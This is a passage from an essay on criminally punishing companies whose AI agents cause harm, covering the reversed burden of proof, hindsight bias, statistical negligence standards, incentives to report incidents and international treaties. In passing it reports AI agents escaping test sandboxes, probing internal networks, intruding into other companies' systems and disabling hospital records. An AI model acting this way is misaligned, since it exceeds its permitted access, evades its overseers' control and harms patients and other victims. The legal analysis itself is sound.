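| The company developed the agent and was using it | Prosecutor | Account records, technical files and employees' testimony |
| The company took reasonable precautions | Company | Sandbox tests, alerts, staff responses and experts on other developers' practices |

The company would have a strong defence if outside specialists had tried to break the sandbox before the test and staff with the power to stop the agent had watched it. The company would probably lose if staff had seen the agent probing the internal network a week earlier and let the test continue.

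It could also blame the hospital for having no paper copy of the patient's allergies. This might not help much, because Slabe would let prosecutors prove that the system "materially contributed" to the harm.

The reversed burden of proof is particularly useful when the evidence is abroad. British prosecutors might wait months for American help to obtain the company's safety tests. Under this offence they wouldn't need the tests, because a company that kept them secret couldn't prove its defence. Prosecutors would still have to show whose agent it was, which might be difficult without the company's logs. And if the company ignored the trial, a Californian court wouldn't enforce the fine.

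### Are damages enough?

The best argument for making carelessness with AI a crime is that a conviction condemns the offender, which an award of damages doesn't do. The prospect of larger financial penalties is a poor reason by itself, since regulatory fines and American damages can far exceed the fines courts have imposed on companies for causing deaths. Slabe expects few convictions but hopes the threat of one will make companies more careful.

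He also argues that victims may have commercial reasons not to sue. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage, which he considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. But a state can bring a civil suit without the victim, as California did, so this argument supports public enforcement but not necessarily criminal enforcement.

The company also holds most of the evidence about its precautions. Slabe cites METR on how complex and expensive it is to investigate agents' behaviour, and a prosecutor's office has less technical expertise than a leading AI company. The EU's new product rules deal with part of this problem in civil cases, but they wouldn't help a company like Hugging Face.

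### Objections to punishing carelessness

Many criminal lawyers think people deserve punishment only for risks they chose to take, and nobody chooses a risk they never noticed. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied in 1961 that someone can be to blame for not thinking if she had the ability and a fair opportunity to think. His argument is a stronger reason to punish an engineer who overlooks an obvious danger than one who makes a clerical slip. The objection to punishing carelessness is also weaker for a company, which can't go to prison and can be blamed for how it organises its work even if no employee saw the danger.

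Hindsight is a more practical problem. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who didn't know if a flood would happen thought the risk was too small to justify the cost. Most of those who knew one had happened said the city was negligent for not taking the precautions. A jury that has heard about the patient in Leeds may likewise decide that any missing precaution was obviously necessary.

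Courts could reduce this bias by judging a company against standards written before the accident, and statistics might help too. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, suggests calling an AI system negligent if it causes injuries more often than the combined average for people and AI systems doing the same work. Suppose human advisers answer 900,000 questions about drug doses and make 90 harmful errors, while AI systems answer 100,000 and make two. The combined rate is 92 errors per million, so a chatbot that makes 50 per million passes. If AI systems later answer 900,000 of the million questions and each group's error rate stays the same, the combined rate falls to 28 per million, and the same chatbot fails.

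This standard becomes stricter as AI improves, and it doesn't depend on how shocking one accident was. It suits drug advice and driving, where there is plenty of data. It is much less useful for an agent that escapes once. A company could also meet the standard despite ignoring a cheap way to prevent a particular death.

Under the reversed burden of proof, jurors would have to convict a developer even if they thought there was a 45% chance that it had taken reasonable precautions. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld such a rule for false advertising in 1991, and the US Supreme Court let New York put the burden of proving a partial defence to murder on the accused in 1977. The risk of a wrongful conviction seems acceptable when the penalty is a fine on a company that knows its own safeguards, but not when an engineer could go to prison. A milder version would make the company produce some evidence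 of its precautions, and then make the prosecutor disprove them beyond reasonable doubt. This would protect innocent companies better but lose much of the offence's advantage.

The strongest objection is that companies might stop looking for accidents or telling anyone about them. Anthropic discovered its own three intrusions by searching its records after the Hugging Face attack. If each one could have led to a prosecution, its lawyers might have advised against the search. Losing that information could be serious because state AI laws arguably didn't require anyone to report even the Hugging Face attack, according to an analysis Slabe cites.

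Legislators could make reports compulsory and punish concealment more heavily than the accident itself. Slabe would already accept strict liability for missed reporting deadlines. Legislators could also copy American aviation, where pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can often avoid a penalty, though not for accidents or crimes. AI companies could have similar protection for escapes that hurt nobody. The proposed defence would also help, because a company with no test results or incident records would struggle to prove it had been careful. But companies would still have less reason to publish what they found.

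These protections should come into force with the offence, not later.

### Could countries agree on one standard?

A treaty could require each member to punish companies whose gross carelessness with AI causes death or serious damage, and let members go further. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez want a common minimum like this because countries help each other more readily when their laws match. They also suggest considering a list of offences for which countries would no longer check dual criminality.

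The United States ratified a similar treaty, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, in 2006, but its laws already punished most of what that treaty covers. A treaty on carelessness with AI would need the consent of two thirds of the Senate and probably a new federal crime, because most American homicide law is state law. The Senate is unlikely to agree while Congress is still debating basic safety rules.

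Under *mutual recognition*, countries keep their own laws but accept each other's decisions. EU countries already enforce many of one another's fines. The United States would have to let its courts collect foreign fines for AI offences, reversing a two-century-old rule. Its refusal to help France investigate Grok suggests that it would not agree to this. A more modest agreement could cover safety checks, so that British regulators, for example, would accept an audit done in California. The United States would then need a federal testing system that other countries trusted, which the SAFE AI Act could create by having government evaluators test models before use.

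The most likely route is for companies to follow the rules of the strictest large market everywhere, because one safety programme is cheaper to run than several. This has partly begun. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that developers of the most advanced models should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Courts in many countries could use these frameworks as evidence of what a careful developer does. The United States wouldn't have to pass a law, as long as it didn't forbid companies from meeting foreign standards.

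But companies can also offer a safer version in Europe and a cheaper one elsewhere, or stay out of Europe altogether. EU rules barely cover testing before release, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped. And even if a company follows EU rules around the world, EU penalties don't apply everywhere it operates. If its agent shut down the records of a hospital in Texas, whether that was a crime would depend only on American law.
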